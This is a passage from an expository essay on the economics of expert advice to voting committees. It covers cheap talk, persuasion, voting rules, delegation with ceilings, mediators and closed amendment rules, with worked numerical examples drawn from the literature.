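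Before the announcement, all three members would agree to ignore the expert. But once A and B know that C will lose, each of them gains 1 by breaking the agreement. C could offer one of them slightly more than 1 to vote no, which is less than the 3 C would otherwise lose, but many committees forbid payments for votes.

The expert has no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth, because every announcement leads to approval. The news network was also indifferent when reporting on the two scandals, but the expert's indifference is more robust because it would persist even if the expert valued the project more in some states than in others.

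An expert who always wants approval can never help a majority that would have rejected the project without advice. If any announcement led to approval, the expert would make it in every state. The project therefore either always passes or never passes. If it always passes, each member gets the same average payoff as from approving it without advice, which a majority had already judged to be a loss.

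*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which full information would have protected the members. There are again three equally likely states, and in each a different member gains 1.1 from the project while the other two lose 1 each. If the members knew the state, the two losers would vote the project down. But a politician who wants approval can run a public test that identifies only one of the losers. The other two members then each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they expect to gain 0.05 and vote yes. The project always passes, and each member loses 0.3 on average.

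Alonso and Câmara assume that everyone sees the true result of the test, as in the prosecutor example. Cheap talk would work equally well in this case. An expert who knew the state could name one of the two losers at random, and would gain nothing by lying because every name leads to approval.

### Which voting rules are exposed

Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, models an expert who has private information about what a proposal would do and uses cheap talk to address a group that will vote on it. The model allows for many voters, policies with several dimensions and a broad class of voting rules. Schnakenberg finds that under every rule that allows the group's preferences to cycle, an expert can persuade the group in a way that lowers every voter's expected payoff.

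A preference cycle can arise when three members choose among roads, schools and parks. Suppose member A ranks roads first, schools second and parks third, B ranks schools first, parks second and roads third, and C ranks parks first, roads second and schools third. Then A and C prefer roads to schools, A and B prefer schools to parks, and B and C prefer parks to roads. Whatever the committee picks, a majority would prefer something else.

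Such a cycle needs several winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. Anyone in all of them would have to prefer roads to schools, schools to parks and parks to roads, which is inconsistent. The expert in the three-member illustration relies on the same three pairs. Each pair approves the project in one state, and no member is on the winning side in every state. *Communication in Collective Choice Environments* (Schnakenberg 2014) describes the general method as obscuring information to appeal to different coalitions at different times.

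A member whose consent is always necessary approves only when the advice leads them to expect a gain, so the expert can't harm everyone. Unanimity protects every member in this way. In the illustration, the member facing −3 votes no, the project fails in every state, and everyone gets 0. A veto for one member protects only that member. Suppose A has a veto and always gains 1, while either B or C loses 3 and the other gains 1, with equal probability. Without advice, B and C both reject the project. If the expert reveals which of them will gain, that member joins A to approve it, and B and C each lose 1 on average.

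Truthful advice can harm every member under any voting rule that gives no member a veto, including simple majority and two-thirds rules. But the losses must be larger under a stricter rule. Suppose approval takes k votes out of n, k members gain 1 and the rest each lose L in every state, and every member is equally likely to be among the losers. Truthful advice then harms everyone in expectation if L is greater than k/(n − k). In a committee of nine, L must exceed 1.25 if approval takes five votes, 2 if it takes six, and 8 if it takes eight.

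Schnakenberg's theorem shows what can happen under a voting rule. It doesn't imply that majority votes usually go wrong this way, and a committee whose median is the same in every state is safe under majority rule. But the theorem challenges accounts like Gilligan and Krehbiel's, which explain a legislature's procedures by how much information they draw out of experts, because a procedure that draws out more information can leave every member worse off.

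Unanimity also has a drawback. In the earlier committee with standards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a recommended project has an average quality of 0.65. That is below the strictest member's standard, so under unanimity no project passes and the other two members lose the benefit of the advice.

Unanimity may do less harm when the expert has to design a test and let everyone see the result. Suppose there are 100 projects, of which 30 are good, and three members who approve a project if its chance of success is at least 50, 60 and 90 percent. Under majority rule, the expert needs the second member's vote, so the expert's best test passes the 30 good projects and 20 bad ones. Under unanimity, the expert also needs the third member's vote, so the test can pass only about three bad projects. Every member is better off under unanimity, because the committee still approves all the good projects and fewer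 bad ones. Alonso and Câmara prove that all voters prefer unanimity when they rank the states in the same order and would agree on the decision if they knew the state.

This advantage depends on the test being visible. If the politician could announce results without a visible test, they would announce a good result for every project, and a stricter voting rule would not lead them to reveal more information.

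### Three ways to limit the damage

*The downsides of information transmission and voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) examines three remedies that leave the voting rule unchanged. A committee can restrict the expert to a plain endorsement or rejection, encourage experts to compete, or consider one dimension of a policy at a time. None removes the harm completely. The first works best because it prevents the worst manipulation and still lets useful information through.

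An endorsement works because it can't single out a coalition. In the three-member illustration, the expert would endorse the project in every state, so the members would learn nothing and vote no. An endorsement could still be informative if the expert shared some of the members' interests. For example, an expert who wanted the project only if it was technically sound would endorse only sound projects.

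Limiting the expert to two messages does little harm in a yes-or-no vote, since the committee has only two options. It can do more harm when the committee must choose a number. The budget committee would lose nothing, because its expert has only two credible messages anyway. But with a bias of 0.01, allowing two messages instead of seven raises the average loss from 0.0033 to 0.0209, so the limit does the most harm when the expert is least biased. The committee must also enforce the limit, which may be hard if the expert can talk to members informally.

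Competition among experts tends to produce more information, but that doesn't always help the members. It would help in Alonso and Câmara's example, where an opponent with proof of the state would reveal which two members would lose from the project, and those two would vote it down. In the three-member illustration, the supporter already tells the whole truth, so an opponent has nothing to add. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives an example in which competition forces two rival politicians to reveal everything, and two of the three voters end up worse off than if they had heard nothing.

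Voting on one dimension at a time can restore a stable median for each vote. But the committee then loses credible comparisons across issues, such as the expert's ranking of two departments, which can be informative even when separate reports on each are not.

Separate votes can also add up to a bad result. Suppose a committee of three votes on three measures, each with an even chance of working. If a measure works, it gives two members +1 and the third −3, with a different loser for each measure. If it fails, the two potential winners lose 2 each. The members know who would lose from each measure if it worked, but only the expert knows whether it will work. Without advice, they reject all three.

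Now the expert endorses each measure that will work. On each vote, two members gain 0.5 on average and the third loses 1.5. Over all three votes, every member loses 0.5. The same two members always decide a given measure, and the expert uses only honest endorsements, so neither splitting the agenda nor restricting the messages prevents the harm. The members could prevent it by agreeing to judge the three measures as a package.

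### Public and private messages

An expert who needs votes may prefer to lobby members one by one, but Du and colleagues show why this can be futile. In their model, the chair of a committee publicly chooses a test of a project, sees the result in private, and decides whether to propose the project. Proposing it slightly lowers her own payoff. She then sends messages to the members, and the project goes ahead if enough of them accept. Each member has a small chance of voting at random, so any vote might be decisive.

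A chair who has decided to propose the project wants every vote she can get. If one private message were more likely than the others to persuade a member to accept, she would always send it, whatever the test had shown. The member therefore learns nothing from her message beyond the fact that she has proposed the project. Proposing the project and saying nothing informative in public can achieve any result that private messages can.

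Public messages can do more if the chair has two *conflicting allies*. Each would accept the project under some beliefs that also make the chair want it, but no such belief would lead both to accept. In one example, the chair gains θ from the project, where θ is uniform between −1 and 1, and she needs only one of two members to accept. The first member gains θ − 0.6 and so accepts if the expected value of θ is at least 0.6. The second gains 0.4 − θ and so accepts if the expected value is at most 0.4.

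The chair would like the project to go ahead whenever θ is positive. But if she proposed it in all those cases, the members would infer that θ averages 0.5, and both would refuse. With private messages, she does best by proposing the project only when θ is above 0.2. This raises the average to 0.6, which is enough for the first member to accept, and gives the chair an average gain of 0.24.

With public messages, she can use a test that separates two kinds of positive result. One covers values of θ from 0.15 to 0.65, which average 0.4, and the other covers the remaining positive values, which average 0.6. She announces which result she has, and either announcement wins exactly one vote. Because her chance of success is the same either way, she has no reason to lie. Her average gain rises to 0.25, the most she could get by deciding alone. If she spoke to the members privately, she would tell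 each one the result that member wanted to hear.

The chair gains slightly, and the members lose. Each member breaks even when the announcement suits them and loses 0.2 when it suits the other, for an average loss of 0.05 compared with having no project. With private messages, the first member breaks even and the second loses 0.08. The public announcements work by persuading different coalitions in different states, as in Schnakenberg's model.

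In larger committees, conflicting allies may not matter much. If the project would pass comfortably anyway, the chair gains almost nothing from an extra vote. Du and colleagues find that when random voting becomes very rare, public messages keep their advantage only if there is a gap in support: a range of beliefs where the project lacks the votes to pass, even though it would have enough at both higher and lower values.

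*Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about private messages. A politician needs just over half the votes. All voters want to elect her if she is good and reject her if she is bad, and they initially think there is a 40 percent chance that she is good. If she is good, she tells everyone so. If she is bad, she picks a bare majority at random, tells them she is good, and tells the rest the truth. In a large electorate, a voter who hears that she is good concludes that the chance is about 57 percent and votes for her, so she always wins.

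The difference is how much the sender values surplus votes. Salcedo's politician needs only a bare majority, so she loses nothing by being honest with the remaining voters, and this honesty makes her claims believable. If she wanted as many votes as possible, like the chair in Du and colleagues' model, she would tell everyone she was good and nobody would believe her. The scheme would also fail if voters compared messages.

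It has a further weakness as a model of committees, because Salcedo's voters each care about making the right choice themselves, whatever the others do. A committee member who cares about the result should ask when their own vote would change it. If the politician is good, everyone votes for her and no single vote matters. A vote is decisive only when she has a bare majority, and that happens only when she is bad. A member who reasons this way would vote against her even after hearing that she is good.

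### Persuading a key member first

Another approach is to convince one member and let that member's support persuade the others. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus building*, study a sponsor who has a detailed report on a project. The report is hard evidence rather than cheap talk, but members must spend time and effort studying it. The sponsor chooses who gets the report and in what order. In the main version of the model, two members must both approve.

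Suppose each member will either gain or lose 1 from the project, and studying the report costs her 0.1. A member who studies it learns whether she will gain or lose. Without the report, she approves the project if her chance of gaining is at least 50 percent. With the report, she finds it worth studying if that chance is between 10 and 90 percent. Outside that range, she votes without studying it.

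The first member has a 60 percent chance of gaining and the second has a 40 percent chance. The second would not approve the project without more information. But their interests overlap, so the second's chance rises to 55 percent if the first gains. The sponsor therefore gives the report only to the first member. If she studies it and approves, the second approves without reading it. The project passes 60 percent of the time. Caillaud and Tirole call this a *persuasion cascade*.

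If the two members' chances were independent, the second member would learn nothing from the first member's approval. The sponsor would have to give the report to the second member, and the project would pass only 40 percent of the time. A cascade is also impossible when good news for one member is bad news for the other, so conflicting allies are no use to a sponsor who hopes that one member's approval will persuade the other, though they can be useful to a chair making public announcements.

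A weaker supporter can be a better person to approach than the strongest one. A member who is 95 percent sure of gaining won't study the report, so the others learn nothing from her approval. Even a smaller increase in the first member's support can reduce the project's chance of passing. If her chance of gaining is 80 percent instead of 60, and the overlap in interests is otherwise the same, her approval raises the second member's chance only to about 46 percent. The second member then has to study the report herself, and the project's chance of passing drops from 60 to 40 percent.

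Cascades can also make a committee easier to persuade than a single person. Some opponents are so sceptical that they would refuse to read the report, but they might follow a colleague who had studied it. Suppose half of potential members are this sceptical and the other half are mild opponents who would read it. If the sceptics follow the mild opponents, a random committee of two, each with a veto, approves the project one and a half times as often as one randomly chosen person.

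Under unanimity, the members have less to fear from this kind of persuasion than from the truthful expert in the three-member illustration, because no one has to accept a project from which she expects to lose. Caillaud and Tirole find that if the members are alike, or if possible gains exceed possible losses, they never benefit from barring the sponsor from talking to one of them. Private conversations between members need not disrupt the cascade either, because a member who has learned that she will gain wants the project to pass as much as the sponsor does. But this result is fragile and could fail if the report left her unsure and wanting a second opinion.

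The same logic may explain why interest groups spend so much effort on legislators who already agree with them. In *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg 2017), groups for which access is costly prefer to give information to allies, who then use it to persuade less sympathetic colleagues. *Persuasive lobbying with allied legislators* adds a limit similar to Caillaud and Tirole's: legislators too closely aligned with the group can't persuade a majority of their peers. In *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, Awad and Minaudier (2025) argue that a policymaker with little formal power over procedure can still be very valuable to a group if she can sway the people who hold vetoes.

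### When members have evidence of their own

Most of these models assume that members know nothing about the facts until someone tells them. If each member has some evidence, an expert can do harm by leading them to ignore it. If nine members want the same thing and each has an independent 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly, a majority vote is right 73 percent of the time. An expert who is right 70 percent of the time is more accurate than any one member, but if they all follow the expert, the committee's accuracy falls to 70 percent.

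Jeong (2017), in *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers*, shows that a biased expert can use simple cheap talk to lead voters to disregard their private information and vote as the expert would like, even though they know about the bias. The expert does this by pushing voters' opinions apart or bringing them together. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* finds that persuasion tends to improve a larger committee's decisions when its members are unlikely to share the same preferences, and to worsen them when they probably do. Like-minded members have more to lose because their votes would have combined their evidence well without the expert.

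Some laboratory evidence suggests that the danger is real. In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) had subjects decide by majority vote and found that hearing an expert's opinion could harm the group as well as help it.

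## Committing in advance to delegation, limits or a mediator

A committee that hears cheap talk can then do whatever it thinks best, so the expert shades the advice. With a bias of 0.1 in the budget problem, the committee's average loss is 0.0308. If it can commit before the advice arrives to letting the expert set any budget up to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.0087.

### Handing over the decision

The simplest commitment is to let the expert set the budget without any limit. The expert then always sets it 0.1 too high, so the committee's loss is 0.1², or 0.0100. The expert gets exactly what he or she wants. (This allows budgets above 1. If 1 is the maximum, the committee's loss is 0.0093.)

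Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegation is better than communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. For a uniform state, he showed that full delegation beats every informative cheap-talk equilibrium, as Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) note in *Optimal limited authority for principal*. This follows from the loss formula for cheap talk. When the number of intervals, N, is two or more, the formula's second term, b²(N²−1)/3, is at least b², which is the whole loss from delegation.

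The committee's loss under cheap talk is greatest relative to its loss under delegation when the bias is small. With a bias of 0.01, the committee loses 0.0033 under cheap talk and 0.0001 under delegation. Delegation uses everything the expert knows, so the committee loses only because the expert's bias shifts the decision.

Full delegation is better for the committee than getting no advice only while the loss from delegating, b², is below 1/12, the loss with no advice. The two are equal at a bias of about 0.289, which is also the standard deviation of the state. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the expert can't credibly tell the committee anything, but the committee still gains by handing over the decision. Above 0.289, the committee does better to choose 0.5 itself.

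The threshold falls if the committee already knows more. If an auditor has established that the right figure is between 0.4 and 0.6, the committee can set 0.5 and lose only 0.0033 on average. Delegating to an expert with a bias of 0.1 would triple that loss.

Dessein also identified cases in which delegating to an intermediary is best. With a bias of 0.3, the expert can't credibly tell the committee anything, and delegating fully to the expert would give the committee a loss of 0.09. But the committee could delegate to someone whose preferred decision is 0.15 higher than its own. The expert's bias relative to this intermediary is only 0.15, which is small enough to credibly report one of two intervals. The committee's loss is then 0.0658, including the loss from the intermediary's own bias.

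### Why the ceiling is 0.9

The committee can do better than full delegation by ruling out the highest budgets. Suppose it sets a ceiling of c. The expert chooses the right figure plus b when that is below the ceiling, and chooses c otherwise. The committee loses b² in each state below c − b, and (c − θ)² in each state above it. Its average loss is

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

Raising the ceiling slightly changes this loss at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. Substituting this ceiling into the formula gives

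average loss = b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9 and the committee's average loss is 0.0087. The ceiling limits the expert only when the right figure is above 0.8. Those figures average 0.9, so the committee would also choose a budget of 0.9 if it knew only that the right figure was above 0.8. The expert's average loss is 0.0027, compared with 0.0408 under cheap talk, so both sides gain.

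Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977. He later pointed out that letting an expert choose from a limited set of options amounts to asking for the facts and promising in advance how to act on them. In 1991 Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed that the best rule in the uniform case is the ceiling at 1 − b.

A floor would add nothing, because this expert never wants less than 0.1. Banning budgets in the middle of the range would hurt the committee. If the expert's favourite budget falls inside a banned gap of width g, the expert picks the closer end of the gap, which is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the favourite. The average budget is therefore no less biased, and the extra error adds g³/12 to the committee's loss.

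Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the ceiling remains the best binding rule even if the committee can respond to some reports at random. Suppose the committee tried to lower the average budget by 0.02 whenever the right figure was below 0.3. This would reduce the bias, and with it the committee's loss by about 0.0011. But the expert would then overstate the figure to get the money back, unless higher reports led to riskier budgets. The added risk would increase the committee's loss by at least 0.0102.

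Whether a simple ceiling is best depends on how likely the different states are. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best permitted set is a single interval, and shows that they hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. An earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), gives a simple test for a constant bias b. Let F(θ) be the probability that the right figure is at most θ, and f(θ) the density at θ. If F(θ) + b·f(θ) rises throughout the range, a ceiling is best. If it falls throughout, the committee should ignore the expert.

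In the budget problem this sum is θ + b, which rises with θ. It would fall if low figures were much more common than high ones. For example, with a bias of 0.1, the committee should ignore the expert if the density drops by a constant percentage greater than 63 percent with each step of 0.1. The expert's overspending on the many low figures would then outweigh the benefit of better information about the few high ones.

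### A mediator who adds noise

A committee that won't give up the decision can use a mediator, a neutral third party who hears the expert in private and recommends a budget, which the committee can reject. Goltsman and colleagues found that the best mediator reduces the committee's loss to b(1 − b)/3, where b is the expert's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.0300.

One way to achieve this is for the mediator to recommend 0.10 if the expert reports a figure below 0.04, 0.18 if the figure is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is higher. With probability 1/126, the mediator instead ignores the report and recommends 0.10.

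One in six recommendations of 0.10 is therefore random. The figure averages 0.02 when the recommendation is genuine and 0.5 when it is random, so the overall average is 0.10 and the committee has no reason to choose anything else. Without the noise, an expert who reported a figure near 0 would get a budget of 0.02, far below the roughly 0.1 he or she wants. The noise makes the committee react less sharply to a low recommendation, so the expert becomes willing to reveal which of three intervals the figure is in, instead of which of two.

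The committee must not see the expert's report, or it would act on that instead of the mediator's recommendation. It also has to trust the mediator to randomize as promised, because randomizing sometimes produces a bad recommendation.

When the bias is at most 1/8, two rounds of ordinary talk can do as well as the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues take the method from earlier work by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. With a bias of 0.1, the expert first says whether the figure is above 0.2. If it isn't, the committee sets 0.1. If it is, the two sides hold a joint lottery, for instance by naming numbers at the same moment and using the sum, so that neither can control the outcome. With probability 4/9 they stop talking and the committee sets 0.6. Otherwise the expert says whether the figure is above 0.4, and the committee sets 0.3 or 0.7. The average loss is again 0.0300. Both sides have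 to stop talking when that is the lottery's result, although on average both would gain from continuing.

The table compares the committee's average loss under these arrangements. With no advice, the loss is 0.0833 whatever the bias.

| Bias | Cheap talk | Mediator | Full delegation | Delegation with a ceiling at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
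| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

A mediator hardly helps when the bias is 0.1, but helps more when the expert can credibly tell the committee little or nothing directly. A ceiling is better than a mediator at every bias below 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the ceiling falls to 0.5, the budget the committee would set without advice, and none of these arrangements helps.

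### Keeping the promise

The large gains in the table depend on a promise that the committee will want to break. The committee can still overrule the expert, and Alonso and Matouschek quote a description of delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned". Suppose the committee has agreed to a ceiling of 0.9 and the expert asks for 0.50. The committee now knows that the right figure is 0.40 and would rather set that. If the expert expects the committee to overrule the request, the request is cheap talk and the loss returns to 0.0308.

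Their model shows how reputation can replace a binding contract. A long-lived committee faces a new expert in each round, and everyone learns the state afterwards. If the committee breaks its promise, later experts go back to cheap talk. With a bias of 0.1, the committee gains 0.0100 once by breaking its promise and loses 0.0222 in every later round. It will therefore keep its promise if each round matters to it at least 31 percent as much as the one before. This threshold is 12 percent with a bias of 0.04 and 60 percent with a bias of 0.25.

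A weaker commitment can achieve much of the same gain. Kolotilin and colleagues study a decision-maker who can rule out some actions in advance but can't promise to follow the advice. Suppose the budget committee rules out every figure except 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the expert recommends 0.3, the committee infers that the right figure is between 0.1 and 0.3. It would like to set 0.2, but it has ruled that out, and 0.1 is no better than 0.3. The committee therefore has no reason to reject this recommendation or any of the others. Its average loss is 0.0113, not much more than under full delegation.

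Limiting its own options helps the committee even with a bias of 0.3, when ordinary cheap talk is useless. If the committee allows only the decisions 0.34 and 0.66, its loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0577. Kolotilin and colleagues use this reasoning to explain university tenure. The university remains free to reject a department's recommendation, but it commits to either promoting the candidate or letting them go, which rules out compromises such as a raise without tenure.

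A committee might instead delegate but keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping the veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes this finding with a model in which it fails. The closed rule in legislatures is also a form of partial delegation, since the floor can reject a bill but not amend it.

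### When the committee has misjudged the expert

The committee has to know the expert's bias to choose the right ceiling. Suppose it sets a ceiling of 0.9 for an expert who wants 0.2 more than the right figure. Its loss is 0.0310, only slightly more than the 0.0293 under the correct ceiling of 0.8. But if the bias is above about 0.35, the committee would do better to ignore the expert than to delegate with a ceiling of 0.9.

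The bias may also vary with the state. Ball and Gao (2023) report in *Benefiting from Bias* that Melumad and Shibano found an interval is still best if the bias changes only moderately as the state rises. If it changes sharply enough, the committee should offer just two options.

Ball and Gao drop the assumption that the expert already knows the facts. Learning them takes effort, which may fail. An expert with a bias of 0.1 who has learned nothing would choose a budget of 0.6. If the committee bans budgets between 0.5 and 0.7, this expert has to settle for one of the two ends. That raises the uninformed expert's loss by 0.01, which is a reason to do the research. When the expert does know the facts, the ban adds only 0.0007 to the committee's loss.

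The gap can even help the committee when the research fails, because the expert is then indifferent between 0.5 and 0.7 and may choose 0.5, the budget an uninformed committee wants. A gap around an unbiased expert's favourite budget would also exclude the committee's favourite. Ball and Gao find that, for a range of research costs, the decision-maker therefore prefers an expert with a small bias to one with none.

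Delegation can also affect what the expert investigates. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who will make the decision learns only which action he prefers. An expert who has to persuade someone else may look for information that is equally useful to both of them, and in those cases communication is better than delegation.

### When something unforeseen turns up

All these arrangements assume that the committee knows the possible states and actions when it makes its promise. If an emergency raises the right figure to 1.5, a ceiling of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.36. The committee could allow exceptions for emergencies, but if only the expert can recognize an emergency, the expert will be tempted to declare one too often.

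A restricted menu can fail when new options appear. The recommendation of 0.3 was credible because the committee couldn't set 0.2. If a budget of 0.2 becomes possible after the expert has spoken, the committee will choose it. An expert who foresees this has a reason to recommend 0.5 instead. To prevent this, the committee must be able to rule out options permanently, including ones nobody had thought of when it drew up the menu.

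### Committees whose members change

In Alonso and Matouschek's model, the experts change but the decision-maker stays. On many committees the members change too, which can make promises harder to keep. If members care about results only while they serve, and each has a 50% chance of leaving before the next round, that round matters to them at most half as much as the present one. A weight of one half is enough to sustain the ceiling with a bias of 0.1, but not with a bias of 0.25.

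New members may also want something different. Suppose a new median member wants 0.1 less than the one who agreed to the 0.9 ceiling. The expert's bias is now 0.2 relative to the new median member, who gains 0.04 instead of 0.01 by overruling a request. To keep the old promise, the new median member would have to value each round at least 60 percent as much as the one before.

But a committee can also bind itself in a way an individual cannot, by making its decisions hard to reverse. In the earlier committee, one member wants the right figure, one wants 0.2 less and one wants 0.1 more. When the right figure is 0.40, the expert asks for 0.50, and a motion to set 0.40 instead would pass two to one. If overruling the expert requires unanimity, the third member will block the motion, because 0.50 is exactly what that member wants. The committee can then keep its promise to accept the expert's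 figure even if it doesn't care about its reputation.

The unanimity requirement provides this protection only while some member shares the expert's leaning, and it also makes a badly chosen ceiling harder to correct. It doesn't work if a simple majority can repeal it after hearing the expert's request.

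## Restricting amendments to a specialist committee's bill

A majority of the US House of Representatives often votes for a closed rule, which stops it from amending a specialist committee's bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel asked why a majority would limit its own influence over the law.

One argument for restricting amendments starts from the floor's need for information. Members of Congress cast from hundreds to just over a thousand recorded votes in each two-year Congress. The political scientist Pamela Ban points out that they usually gain detailed knowledge only of the issues their own committees handle, so they depend on colleagues for the rest. But a committee that expects the floor to rewrite its bill has less reason to study the subject and more reason to hide what it finds.

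### The order of moves

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's game, the floor first chooses an open or a closed rule and can't change it later. The specialist committee then decides whether to put in the work of becoming an expert, for example by holding hearings or assigning staff to the problem. Finally, the committee proposes a bill, and the floor decides on it as the rule allows.

In the budget problem, the specialist committee is the expert, and it wants 0.1 more than the right figure. Suppose the status quo is a budget of 0.5, which the floor would also choose without advice.

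Under the open rule, the floor can amend the bill freely, so the bill is only a recommendation and the result is the same as with cheap talk. An expert committee's bill cuts the floor's average loss from 0.0833 to 0.0308. The committee's loss is 0.01 higher than the floor's in both cases, so it also falls by 0.0525. The committee will therefore become an expert only if doing so costs less than 0.0525.

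The floor also gains 0.0525 from the committee's work but bears none of the cost. Together, the two sides would benefit from expertise at any cost up to 0.105. If the cost is 0.08, the committee doesn't do the work, because it ignores the floor's gain.

### How a closed rule draws out information

Now suppose the floor has chosen a closed rule and the committee has learned that the right figure is 0.30. The committee proposes 0.40. The floor works this out and would like to cut the bill to 0.30, but it can't. Since 0.40 is closer to 0.30 than the status quo is, the floor passes the bill. The committee has no reason to disguise the right figure, because an honest bill gets it exactly the budget it wants.

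The committee has a reason to mislead the floor when the right figure is close to the status quo. If the right figure is 0.55, the committee wants 0.65, but the floor would rather keep the status quo of 0.5. The committee would be tempted to propose 0.72, as if the right figure were 0.62. The floor expects this, so it distrusts bills that are moderately above the status quo. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, it rejects every bill between 0.5 and 0.9.

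| Right figure | Committee's bill | Final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Right figure plus 0.1 | The bill |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | A bill the floor rejects | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.8 | Right figure plus 0.1 | The bill |

When the committee proposes 0.9, the floor knows only that the right figure is between 0.6 and 0.8. Those figures average 0.7, which is as far from 0.9 as from 0.5, so the floor is willing to pass the bill. In the first and last rows, which cover 60 percent of cases, the floor can infer the figure exactly.

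The floor's average loss is 0.0153, about half its loss under the open rule. The final budget is on average 0.1 too high, which causes a distributional loss of 0.01. Unpredictable error causes an informational loss of 0.0053, compared with 0.0308 under the open rule, which has no distributional loss.

The closed rule also gives the committee more reason to learn. The committee's loss is 0.0933 if it remains ignorant and 0.0053 if it becomes an expert, so it will become an expert even if the effort of learning lowers its payoff by up to 0.0880.

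| Cost of expertise | Open rule: floor's loss | Closed rule: floor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0525 | 0.0308 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0525 to 0.0880 | 0.0833, since the committee doesn't learn | 0.0153 |
| Above 0.0880 | 0.0833, since the committee doesn't learn | 0.0833, since the committee doesn't learn |

If expertise costs more than 0.0880, a closed rule isn't enough to encourage it, and the floor has to find another way. Gilligan and Krehbiel suggest paying for the committee's staff, which lowers its costs, or appointing members whose preferences are closer to the floor's.

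### Why the status quo matters

With a status quo of 0.5, the closed rule leaves the floor worse off than full delegation, which has a loss of 0.0100. Because the floor can reject the bill, the committee has a reason to hide figures near and just above 0.5. This illustrates Dessein's finding that a veto typically hurts the decision-maker.

A different status quo can remove the problem. Suppose the budget defaults to 0.9 if the floor rejects the bill. When the right figure is below 0.8, the committee proposes what it wants, and the floor prefers that to 0.9. When the right figure is higher, the committee would like more than 0.9, but the floor refuses. The result is the same as delegation with a ceiling of 0.9, and the floor's loss is only 0.0087.

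Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, credit the general result to Tymofiy Mylovanov, but they doubt that legislatures could often use it. The floor would first have to change the status quo by passing another bill, which a different, unbiased committee would have to prepare.

A bad status quo can also let an ignorant committee get the bill it wants. If the status quo is 0.2, a committee that has learned nothing can propose 0.6. The floor passes the bill because 0.2 is further from the average right figure of 0.5 than 0.6 is. The floor's loss is then 0.0933, compared with 0.0833 if it had kept the right to amend.

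### When the committee's preferences are further from the floor's

Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that a closed rule is worthwhile only if the committee isn't too biased. By their formulas, the floor should choose the closed rule if the bias is below about 0.157, however hard expertise is to acquire, and the open rule if the bias is above about 0.2. Between these values, the closed rule is useful only if the committee wouldn't acquire expertise without it.

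Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, reached a more favourable conclusion about like-minded specialists. They found that the closed rule's informational gain exceeds its distributional loss no matter how far the committee's preferences are from the floor's. Their results are quite different for specialists with opposed preferences.

The earlier conclusion can fail, for example when the committee's bias is 0.2. Gilligan and Krehbiel's formula doesn't apply at that bias, because it depends on the committee revealing figures above 0.5 plus three times its bias, which would be 1.1 and outside the range. The formula would give the floor a loss of 0.0827 under the closed rule, compared with 0.0608 under the open rule.

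In another equilibrium at this bias, the committee proposes 0.2 more than the right figure when that figure is below 0.3, and the floor agrees. If the figure is between 0.3 and 0.5, the floor keeps 0.5. If it is above 0.5, the committee proposes 0.9 and the floor passes it. The floor's loss is 0.0363, well below its loss under the open rule.

Under the open rule, a committee with a bias of 0.25 or more conveys nothing, so the floor's loss is 0.0833. The closed rule can't be worse than that if the status quo is 0.5, because the floor can always reject the bill. But if the status quo were so bad that the floor had to accept any bill, the closed rule would amount to full delegation, which is worse than no advice when the bias is above 0.289.

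### Keeping a promise not to amend

The argument so far assumes that the floor chooses the rule before the committee starts work. In practice, the House Rules Committee writes a rule after the specialist committee reports its bill, and the floor then votes on that rule. By then the floor may want to amend the bill. If the committee proposes 0.40, the floor knows the right figure is 0.30 and would gain 0.01 by amending. If the committee proposes 0.9, the floor would gain 0.04 on average by cutting the budget to 0.7.

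Reputation could prevent this, as it can with delegation. Suppose that once the floor breaks its promise, committees expect an open rule forever. Even if expertise is free, the floor will resist the larger temptation only if each round matters to it at least 72 percent as much as the one before. This promise is harder to keep than delegation with a ceiling of 0.9, for which the figure was 31 percent.

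Gilligan and Krehbiel acknowledge the problem but argue that precedents and standing rules make it hard for a short-sighted majority to change procedures. The House also gives procedural power to party leaders and members of the Rules Committee, who tend to be senior, relatively moderate and concerned about their reputations.

Perhaps the floor doesn't need to promise in advance to restrict amendments. *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks 1999) lets the floor choose the rule after it has seen the bill. If the policy has more than one dimension, the floor almost always chooses a closed rule. A majority would usually prefer some small change to the open-rule outcome, so a committee can look for a bill that makes such a change and win a vote to protect it. But Banks found that the final policy may be almost the same as under the open rule, so a legislature could use closed rules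 all the time without giving its committees much extra influence.

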